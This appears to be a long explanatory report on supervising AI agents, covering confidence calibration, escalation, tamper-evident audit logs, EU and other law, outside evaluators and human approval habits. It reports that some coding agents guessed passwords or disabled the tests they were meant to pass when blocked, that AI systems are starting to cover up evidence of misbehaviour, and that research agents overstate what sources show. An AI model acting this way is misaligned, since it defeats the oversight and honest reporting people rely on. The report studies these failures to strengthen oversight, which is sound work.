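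At the end of a run, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the model's word probabilities averaged above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Mean confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

Li and colleagues trace this to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. They found explicit switches in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. One question asked for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first looked for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% and then 65% confidence. It switched to headmasters whose students won Nobel Prizes, at 60%, and then combined the two clues, at 55%. The combined search led to the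 right man, and confidence rose to 95%. A rule that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60% would have stopped this one at the combined search.

An agent's confidence during a run is mostly about its current path, which it may soon abandon. Confidence had almost no correlation with the final outcome before the agent last switched paths, but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 afterwards. This held for easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

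Stopping runs early because of low confidence would end many that would have succeeded. Halfway through, a rule that flags every run below 90% confidence would catch 96% of failures, but it would flag about 93% of all runs. Only 64% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of runs overall. At the end of a run, the same rule catches 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs it flags are failures. This makes it useful for deciding which questions to try again, but it doesn't justify releasing the answers with at least 90% confidence, because combining these averages suggests that roughly a third of them were still wrong.

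Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on confidence. In the first, the agent paused to rethink whenever its confidence dropped during a run. In the second, the agent finished the run and, if its confidence was below 90%, started again with a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong. Starting again produced more correct answers in a similar number of steps, for both models and on all three benchmarks.

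The gap between 77% and 31% is an uncertain measure of overconfidence, because the main experiment asked agents how likely each step was to produce useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. When the researchers asked one model about the final answer instead, its confidence was again uninformative early on and much more informative at the end. The finding about timing is therefore more secure than the estimate of how overconfident agents are.

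This may not apply to all kinds of work. On command-line tasks, three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through. Agents switched paths less often on these tasks, perhaps because their commands had already changed files, which made it harder to start over. In programming, Kaddour and colleagues found that reviewing agents grew more doubtful during most runs, but by about the same amount whether the run later succeeded or failed.

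A separate monitor may give better early warnings than the agent's own confidence. Li and colleagues had one model monitor another's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence scored higher, at 0.93 compared with 0.81. The study tested only one pair of models on one benchmark.

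Waiting until the end is acceptable for the clinic study because searching and reading change nothing outside the run. Before an irreversible step, such as deleting the old database, a fixed stop for approval is safer than a confidence threshold.

### Getting better numbers

The cheapest remedy is to change the reviewing agent's instructions. Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a fix would work, which raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the fix 25%, and it did fail. Across all tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

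For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new instruction to look for bugs lowered confidence by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong, so it didn't help identify failures. A simple statistical correction of the original confidence estimates worked better, giving a calibration error of 0.01. For Claude Opus 4.5, the instruction lowered confidence more on bad code, and the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

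Another approach is to estimate confidence from the whole trace rather than from what the agent says about itself. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) of Salesforce computed 48 features from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word fragment as it writes. These included how uncertain the first and last steps were, how much the uncertainty fluctuated within a step, and how it changed between steps. A few hundred runs with known outcomes were enough to fit a simple formula that predicts success from these features.

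| Benchmark | Calibration error: stated confidence | Calibration error: trace features | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: trace features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Calibration improved far more than ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, the method mostly lowered confidence scores to a realistic level and did little to distinguish successes from failures. The formula also transferred badly between unlike tasks. When fitted on another set of multiple-choice questions, it had a calibration error of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. A version fitted on seven benchmarks did better on GAIA, which was not one of the seven, with an error of 0.118 and an AUROC of 0.65. The method needs word probabilities, which many suppliers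 of closed models don't provide. The experiments also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1.

A developer can also train the agent itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent attempt each task six times and state its confidence at every step. Once an attempt had ended, each of its steps earned a reward of

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is one minus the Brier penalty, and on average the agent earns most by stating its true chance. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% costs an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 90% costs 0.57.

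Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on household chores in a text-based simulation. Across four versions of the training, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. Much of the drop in calibration error came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and an agent that always stated its average success rate would also have a calibration error near zero. The agent's confidence also became somewhat better at separating successful attempts from failed ones, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the most confident tenth of those steps, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

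The agent had learned which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was no better than before at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. An organisation could use such an agent's confidence to decide which tasks to give to a person, but not to choose between two of its answers to the same task. In a second simulated environment, the agent did get better at judging its own attempts, though only in the early steps. Results from a larger version of the model were consistent with these, but nobody has shown that the method works as well on the models organisations now use.

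### Confidence in a single claim

A single confidence score for a whole research report is too coarse to act on. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* that if three of a response's four claims are right, an overall confidence of 70% doesn't tell the reader which one to doubt. They split each response into short claims, scored them separately, and corrected the scores against known answers. On trivia questions this reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.090 to 0.006, although the AUROC also fell, from 0.77 to 0.62. On questions built around popular misconceptions the error was 0.41, because the model's confidence reflected the same misconceptions. For such questions they recommend searching for outside evidence or cross-examining the model for contradictions, which had an error of 0.11.

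Research reports are harder to score than trivia because, as *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) notes, they have no reference answers, which makes direct calibration largely infeasible. We can still check whether a claim is worded more firmly than its sources allow. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call such overstatement smoothing. In the clinic study, an agent might claim that reminders reduce missed appointments when the cited studies found an effect only among younger patients.

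Singha Roy and colleagues use an automatic method that picks out a report's main conclusions and searches the cited documents for evidence for and against them. A model then scores each claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and the researchers consider claims that score 3 or more materially misleading. Across four sets of research questions, about a quarter of the claims from GPT-5.6 Sol reached that level, compared with about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and around nine in ten for Gemini Deep Research. These shares may be too high, since a human reader agreed with only 62% of the flags in a sample.

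One cause of overclaiming is that agents often don't read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%; both worked mainly from search results. Giving the agents the full documents and telling them to match their wording to the evidence cut the share of materially smoothed claims from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Neither change alone reduced it nearly as much. An analyst can reduce overclaiming by making both changes, and can check in the trace whether the agent opened each source.

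### When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent that doubts its work can pass the decision to someone else, which is called escalation. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) extends the confidence rule to an agent that can hand its task to a more senior one. If the senior succeeds with probability *q*, a handover costs γ, an error costs *L*, and finishing the run would cost another *r*, the agent should escalate when its chance of success is below

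*q* − γ/*L* + *r*/*L*.

If the senior is always right, a handover takes one hour and an error wastes 20 hours, the confidence threshold below which the agent should escalate at the end of a run is again 95%. If the senior is right only 90% of the time, the threshold drops to 85%. With that same senior and two hours of work left, it rises back to 95%, because handing over early saves the agent that work. The formula compares escalating now with finishing alone and doesn't include the option of escalating later.

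Agents often fail to ask for information they need. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or made unclear. One request was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agents could put questions to a simulated colleague who knew the answers. With all the facts supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to work out what to ask, it solved 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%, and asked about only 14% of the gaps. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10%.

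An agent needs to be able to ask questions during the run as well as before it, because most gaps become visible only once the work is under way, as when the engineer's agent first finds a blank consent field. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could see only the task description, compared with 61% when it could explore the data.

Trinh and colleagues score both kinds of mistake with Ask-F1, which combines the share of gaps the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were relevant, using the same formula as the F1 score for detecting false claims. An agent that uncovers four of five gaps by asking fifty questions scores 0.145. The measure discourages indiscriminate asking, but it doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. If a question takes six minutes to answer and a wrong assumption wastes 20 hours, answering fifty questions takes five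 hours, which is less than the time lost to one missed gap. A minor formatting choice may not justify even one question. Training on a reward based on Ask-F1 improved a smaller model's questions and its success rate, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

The person's availability matters too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that can search for a missing fact itself or ask a person who is often busy. The best policy is to ask after a set number of failed searches, then keep searching while waiting as long as another search is worth the effort. If an answer takes ten minutes of the person's time and the expected wait adds another 20, a three-minute search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10%.

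Agents also carry on when they have ample evidence that they need help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put obstacles such as read-only folders in the way of coding agents based on eight models. In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent collected enough evidence to show that it needed help, typically within the first ten of its 80 permitted steps. A third of the runs still used all 80 steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass, and every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had collected that evidence.

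Giving the agents a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also cut the share of runs with improper requests made after the evidence had come in, from 3.89% to 0.68%. However, agents with the tool handed over a few problems that a retry would have solved, and one model hardly used the tool. For that model, a simple program that checked for signs of an obstacle and prompted a review worked better. After the researchers removed the obstacles, 21.8% of tasks were solved with the program and 7.6% without it.

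These interventions don't depend on the agent stating an accurate probability. A refused permission or a series of failed searches is visible in the trace, so an organisation can set rules for such events. Missing requirements are harder to catch this way because they may produce no error message. A person taking over from the agent also needs to know what it has already done and tested. The agents' requests for help almost always named the obstacle, but 36% described this earlier work only partly, so the person would have to find out the rest.

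## What records make an agent's work auditable, and what does the law require?

Suppose three months after the database migration, a customer complains about a newsletter they never agreed to receive. The engineer has left the company, the supplier has replaced the model, and the agent wrote in its work report that there were no errors. The retailer has to find out whether the agent changed this customer's consent, who allowed it to, and how many other customers have the same problem. Work reports leave out much of what a trace contains, so the investigation needs records that the agent did not write and could not change.

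### What an auditor must be able to reconstruct

- **Request:** who asked for the work, when and in what words, including later corrections.
- **Agent:** the exact model version and not only the product name, the standing instructions, and the version of the harness.
- **Access:** which accounts, files and tools the agent could reach, and which of them it had permission to use.
- **Actions:** every tool call in full, with its time, including calls that failed and calls that a policy check blocked.
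- **Results:** what came back from each call, and not only whether it succeeded.
- **Approvals:** who approved what, and what they had in front of them when they did.
- **Handoffs:** which agent passed work to which other agent, with what instructions and permissions.

Handoffs are easy to neglect. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without critical thought. When agents delegate in a chain, a small misunderstanding can pass all the way down, because each agent receives an instruction that looks acceptable. For example, the engineer might ask for the records to stay unchanged, but a coordinating agent might tell a copying agent that the consent field must not be blank, because the new database rejects blanks. The copying agent might then fill in the blank fields. An auditor needs the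 wording of each handoff to find where the meaning changed.

A good record of one step in that migration might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Run 88, step 412, 02:14:07 |
| Request | The engineer's ticket: "Copy all customer records without changing their content" |
| Agent | Model version, harness version and a copy of the standing instructions |
| Access | An account that can read the old database and write to the new one, but cannot delete |
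| Action | A command that copies customers 410,001 to 420,000, and sets consent to "no" where the old field contains N and to "yes" everywhere else |
| Result | 10,000 rows written, no errors |
| Approval | The engineer approved "copy customer table" at 01:40, from a screen that did not display the command |
| Handoff | From the coordinating agent, with the instruction "consent must not be blank" |

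The result line is true but doesn't show the fault. The auditor finds it in the command, where "everywhere else" includes the blank fields. The auditor then searches the log and finds the same rule in all 200 batches, so the error is systematic. The approval doesn't cover the rule, because the engineer never saw it. The auditor learns from the handoff where the rule came from.

To find out which customers the error affected, the auditor also needs the old values from a backup of the old database. Without that backup, the auditor can use the log to establish what the rule did, but can't identify the customers affected. Before the migration starts, a retailer should therefore decide what evidence to keep.

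### Why the agent must not control its own log

A log that the agent writes is another report by the agent on its own work. The software that carries out the agent's tool calls should write the log instead, and the agent's account should have no permission to change it. Telling the agent to leave the log alone is not enough, because Chen and colleagues saw some agents guess passwords or disable tests when they were blocked. In an October 2026 post listed in its *Updates*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, recommends treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

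An append-only log accepts new records but refuses to edit or delete old ones. That protection depends on whoever administers the storage. Hash chaining makes tampering detectable even if the protection fails. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and a change of one character produces a completely different fingerprint. Each record *r* gets a fingerprint *h* that also depends on the one before it:

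*h*₄₁₂ = *H*(*h*₄₁₁, *r*₄₁₂).

If someone later edits the record of step 412, its fingerprint and those of all later steps no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from step 412 onwards. To make this detectable, the logging software can send the latest fingerprint every minute to a system the intruder can't reach, such as an auditor's server. The recalculated fingerprints would then not match the copies. Records from the last minute remain vulnerable, since someone could delete them from the end of the log before the software sends the next copy.

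Some logs arrange the fingerprints in a tree instead of a chain. An auditor can then confirm that one record is in a log of a million by checking about 20 fingerprints (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20), without seeing the other records. Certificate Transparency, a public system for detecting wrongly issued website certificates, works this way.

### What an intact log leaves open

Hash chaining protects records after the software has written them. It can't reveal an action that never reached the log, such as a command the agent ran through a second connection. The engineer can look for such gaps by comparing the agent's log with the database's own log. If the agent's log contains 200 writes and the database's contains 203, three writes bypassed the logging software.

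A complete log also does not prove that the work was right. In the clinic study, even if the log listed all six statistical models the agent tried, an auditor would still need statistical judgement to decide which ones belonged in the report.

An agent's motive is even harder to establish. A log may show that a command was refused at 01:51 and that the agent used an administrator password at 01:52. The agent may have thought the password was one of its permitted tools, or it may have knowingly bypassed the refusal. Its written reasoning, if the log includes any, is some evidence but not proof. An investigator can interview an employee, but an agent questioned months later generates a new text, possibly with a different model. The retailer can still remove the password from the file without knowing why the agent used it.

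### Technical standards for traces

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software monitoring data, defines standard names for generative AI events, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and for details such as the model requested and the model that responded. A related web standard, Trace Context, defines how systems pass an identifier along with a request, so that an investigator can follow the request across several agents.

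These conventions suit debugging better than auditing. They were still under development at the start of 2026, and they make recording message content and tool-call arguments optional, partly because these can contain sensitive data. A retailer that kept the default settings could have a standard trace of step 412 without the command that changed the consents. The conventions also don't provide hash chaining or a full record of who approved what.

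Older security standards fill in some of this. *SP 800-53*, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, calls for audit records to include what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. It also covers protecting logs from unauthorised changes and deciding what a system should do when logging fails. If logging fails during the migration, the safest response is to stop before any step the engineer can't reverse.

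### Privacy, secrecy and storage

A more complete log can do more harm if it leaks. If the retailer logs every row the agent reads, the log becomes a second copy of two million customers' details. For the clinic study, it would be a copy of patient records. Tomašev and colleagues observe that tasks that need a lot of background information expose more private data in the first place.

An auditor rarely needs all of that. The command, the range of customer numbers and a count of each value before and after would have been enough to expose the error in step 412. Logging software can also remove passwords before it writes a record. Replacing an e-mail address with its hash gives only limited protection, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them and compare the results. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

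European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased, which can conflict with keeping a log that nobody can edit. One solution is to encrypt each customer's details in the log under a separate key and destroy the key when the retailer has to erase them. This keeps the chain intact but loses the evidence about that customer. The law has an exception for data that an organisation needs for legal claims, so the retailer should decide, before a request arrives, how long it needs to keep the details.

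Text logs are cheap to store. If each step takes 20 kilobytes and each run has 1,000 steps, 10,000 runs a month produce 1.2 terabytes of logs in six months. Storing that much costs $30 a month at 2.5 US cents per gigabyte per month. Adding a one-megabyte screenshot for each step would raise the cost to about $1,500 a month. Securing and searching the logs will probably cost more than storing them.

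### How many logged actions should an auditor check?

Few auditors can read every action in a long run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ten of them bad, and an auditor checks 100 at random. The first bad action escapes the sample with probability 900/1,000, the second then escapes with probability 899/999, and so on. The chance of missing all ten is

900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35,

so the auditor has about a 65% chance of finding at least one.

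| Bad actions among 1,000 | Chance that a random 100 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | over 99% |

Raising the chance of finding a bad action to 95% takes 258 checks when there are ten bad actions and 950 when there is one. The table's figures also depend on the auditor recognising every bad action on sight. If the auditor notices 56% of them, as the worker in the earlier model did, the 65% chance falls to about 44%.

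Random samples therefore catch repeated errors reliably but usually miss isolated ones. The consent rule was in all 200 batches, so a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include it. A sample of that size would miss a single deletion of the old database nine times out of ten.

To find isolated errors, the auditor should choose actions by what they could damage. In the migration, perhaps 60 of the 1,000 actions delete something, change a permission, switch off a rule or use a password. The auditor could check all 60 and spend the remaining 40 checks on a random sample of the other 940. If there is a single bad action and it has a 50% chance of being among the 60, the probability of finding it is about 52%, compared with 10% for a purely random sample of 100. This plan beats the random sample whenever the chance that the bad action is among the 60 exceeds 6%, their share of all actions.

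The plan does worse if the auditor has misjudged where the danger lies. If there are ten bad actions and all are among the 940 routine ones, the chance of finding at least one drops from 65% to 35%. That is a reason to keep some random checks and to have software search all 1,000 actions for anything a rule can describe, such as a command that changes a permission.

### What the EU AI Act requires

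The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on such records, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
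| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits, how to interpret its output and how to collect and read its logs |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers with the authority to act, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

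Article 12 requires less than the auditor's list above. In the text reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must support three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after sale, and monitoring it in use. The article specifies fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. It doesn't mention hash chains, approvals or handoffs between agents. A provider could argue that a thin log meets these purposes, though a log without the agent's commands would make monitoring difficult. Article 14 assumes that overseers can notice problems and intervene, but whether they can in practice is an empirical question.

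A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring, access to public benefits, parts of education and policing, and the safety of critical infrastructure. Annex I lists the product laws, including those on medical devices. Some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt. The interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied would probably be covered if an employer used it to evaluate candidates in the EU. A retailer's database migration would not be covered, nor would a statistical study of text-message reminders that isn't used to make decisions about individual patients.

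A company's legal duties depend more on how it uses an agent than on how the product is labelled. One that uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

None of these five articles applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, says the new timetable covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all five articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article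 12*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the postponement was meant to ensure the necessary technical standards were ready first.

The postponement doesn't cover some other transparency rules. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the example of systems that interact directly with people. If the retailer's agent answered customers' complaints about the newsletter, its provider would have to ensure that customers could tell they were dealing with an AI.

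Data protection law already applies to the migration, whatever its risk class. A company that relies on consent has to be able to demonstrate that each person gave it. The retailer can't do that for customers whose fields were blank, and "yes" entries in the new database don't prove that they consented. Accidentally changing personal data can also count as a breach, which a company must report to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless harm to people is unlikely. A retailer with the command from step 412 could work out the extent of the problem within that time.

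### Singapore and the United States

Singapore has guidance written specifically for agents. The government's January announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes four groups of measures: limiting the agent's tasks, tools and data in advance; making people accountable through checkpoints that need human approval; applying technical controls such as baseline tests and lists of permitted services; and informing and training users. It gives an agent updating a customer database as one example of a risky action. Under this framework, the retailer would set checkpoints before the switch-over and before the deletion.

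According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is also voluntary. In February 2026 the agency began an initiative on standards for AI agents. In an early concept paper on identity and authorisation, NIST asked how an organisation could give each agent its own identity, keep a tamper-proof log of its actions, and link each action to the person who authorised it. Many agents now work under a human user's account, so an auditor can't tell from the account name whether the user or the agent ran a command.

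### Who is liable for what an agent does?

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't be sued or pay damages. Claims are made against the organisation that used it, the company that supplied it, or both. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline liable for the information on its website. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

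The EU withdrew a proposal for separate AI liability rules in 2025, which leaves most claims based on fault to national law. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a manufacturer without the relevant log could lose the case.

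Only individuals can claim compensation under that directive, and not for damage to data used for professional purposes. If the agent damages the retailer's database, the retailer therefore has to rely mainly on its contract with the supplier, which may cap the supplier's liability at a small amount. The retailer would also need to show whose mistake it was. The records from step 412 let it distinguish its own request from the coordinating agent's instruction, but if a different supplier runs the copying agent, both suppliers may deny responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues call for "liability firebreaks", points in a chain of delegation where responsibility stops passing from one party to the next, and want them to be stricter around irreversible actions. The retailer could build one into its contracts by requiring a named person's approval before any deletion.

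### Outside evaluators and what they may publish

A customer can log what an agent does on the customer's own systems, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or how well the developer monitors it. In 2026, developers gave outside evaluators more access to this information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

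In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories such as customer data and model architecture, according to a Ukrainian press report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

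Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In October it was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. It wants evaluators to be independent, which includes not holding equity in the company they evaluate.

The first large assessment after Anthropic's announcement shows how much redaction can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other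 developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Even so, the outside review showed how close Anthropic's estimate of its research speedup was to a factor of two, which readers could not have known from the public report alone. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks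 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Evaluators can also test the systems that produce the records. According to METR's list of publications, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and a later team with a member from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that these well-resourced developers had missed, which is useful evidence for any company building similar monitoring.

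These arrangements depend heavily on the developers' goodwill. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, so a company that disliked its findings could make its work harder.

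Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection that an audit compares a claim with a standard. AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their systems, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk, so an evaluator's verdict rests on judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't examine that judgement or improve on it.

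Much of the migration is easier to audit than that. Before the run, the retailer can write down claims that an outside auditor could test, such as "every consent field in the new database has the same meaning as in the old one" and "nobody deleted anything before the backup test passed". It can also agree in advance with the supplier on which records the auditor will receive and which parts, if any, the supplier may black out.

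## Do people catch an agent's mistakes when they have the means?

During the database migration, the engineer approved copying the customer table on a screen that did not show the command. Even if the screen had shown it, the engineer might not have noticed that the consent rule also covered blank fields. Records and displays help only if the person using them recognises a mistake. In experiments from 2026, people missed between about a quarter and more than four-fifths of the errors put in front of them, depending on the task and on what they could see.

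### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person who approves each step can stop a harmful action before it runs. This takes many short bursts of attention and enough expertise to predict what a command will do. Sometimes the command alone doesn't show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a set-up script, which could contain any instructions.

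Someone who watches a run has to pay attention throughout and recognise trouble from partial signs while the agent keeps working. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how one researcher looked for such a sign. An agent had to classify the leg movements of walking fruit flies, whose left and right legs alternate, so the researcher checked whether the two lines on a plot of leg positions alternated too. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But the plot would still look plausible if a mix-up between two programming languages had shifted every label by one video frame.

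Reviewing an agent's work afterwards removes the time pressure, but the reviewer then has to reconstruct what happened. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A later review is also too late to stop any step that can't be undone.

### What experienced users do

People change how they supervise as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of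 work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve every action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users direct their supervision better. The figures also fit growing complacency, in which people stop checking because nothing has gone wrong lately. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

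The data don't include mistakes that nobody caught, so they can't show what share of an agent's mistakes people catch. In about 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. If that share holds for experienced users, they correct the agent in roughly 3% of turns. That would be excellent supervision if the agent goes wrong in 4% of turns, but poor if it goes wrong in 20%.

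Interruptions could also rise even if users' attention doesn't change, because an agent that no longer stops for approval gives them more opportunities to interrupt. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Long-standing users may also differ from those who tried the product and left, and may have different tasks. Because Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, some of the increase in automatic approval may only reflect users eventually changing a setting.

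### How approval turns into a habit

Later figures make it more plausible that users are complacent, at least about individual prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because users would also approve 97% if they refused only dangerous requests and those made up 3% of the total. Testing whether people notice danger requires showing them requests already known to be dangerous.

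Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a separate model examines each action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

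Anthropic sells the automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer with a live customer database might be more careful. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because they were just as low at the start. The decline could partly reflect that the testers who got through the most prompts clicked quickly all along.

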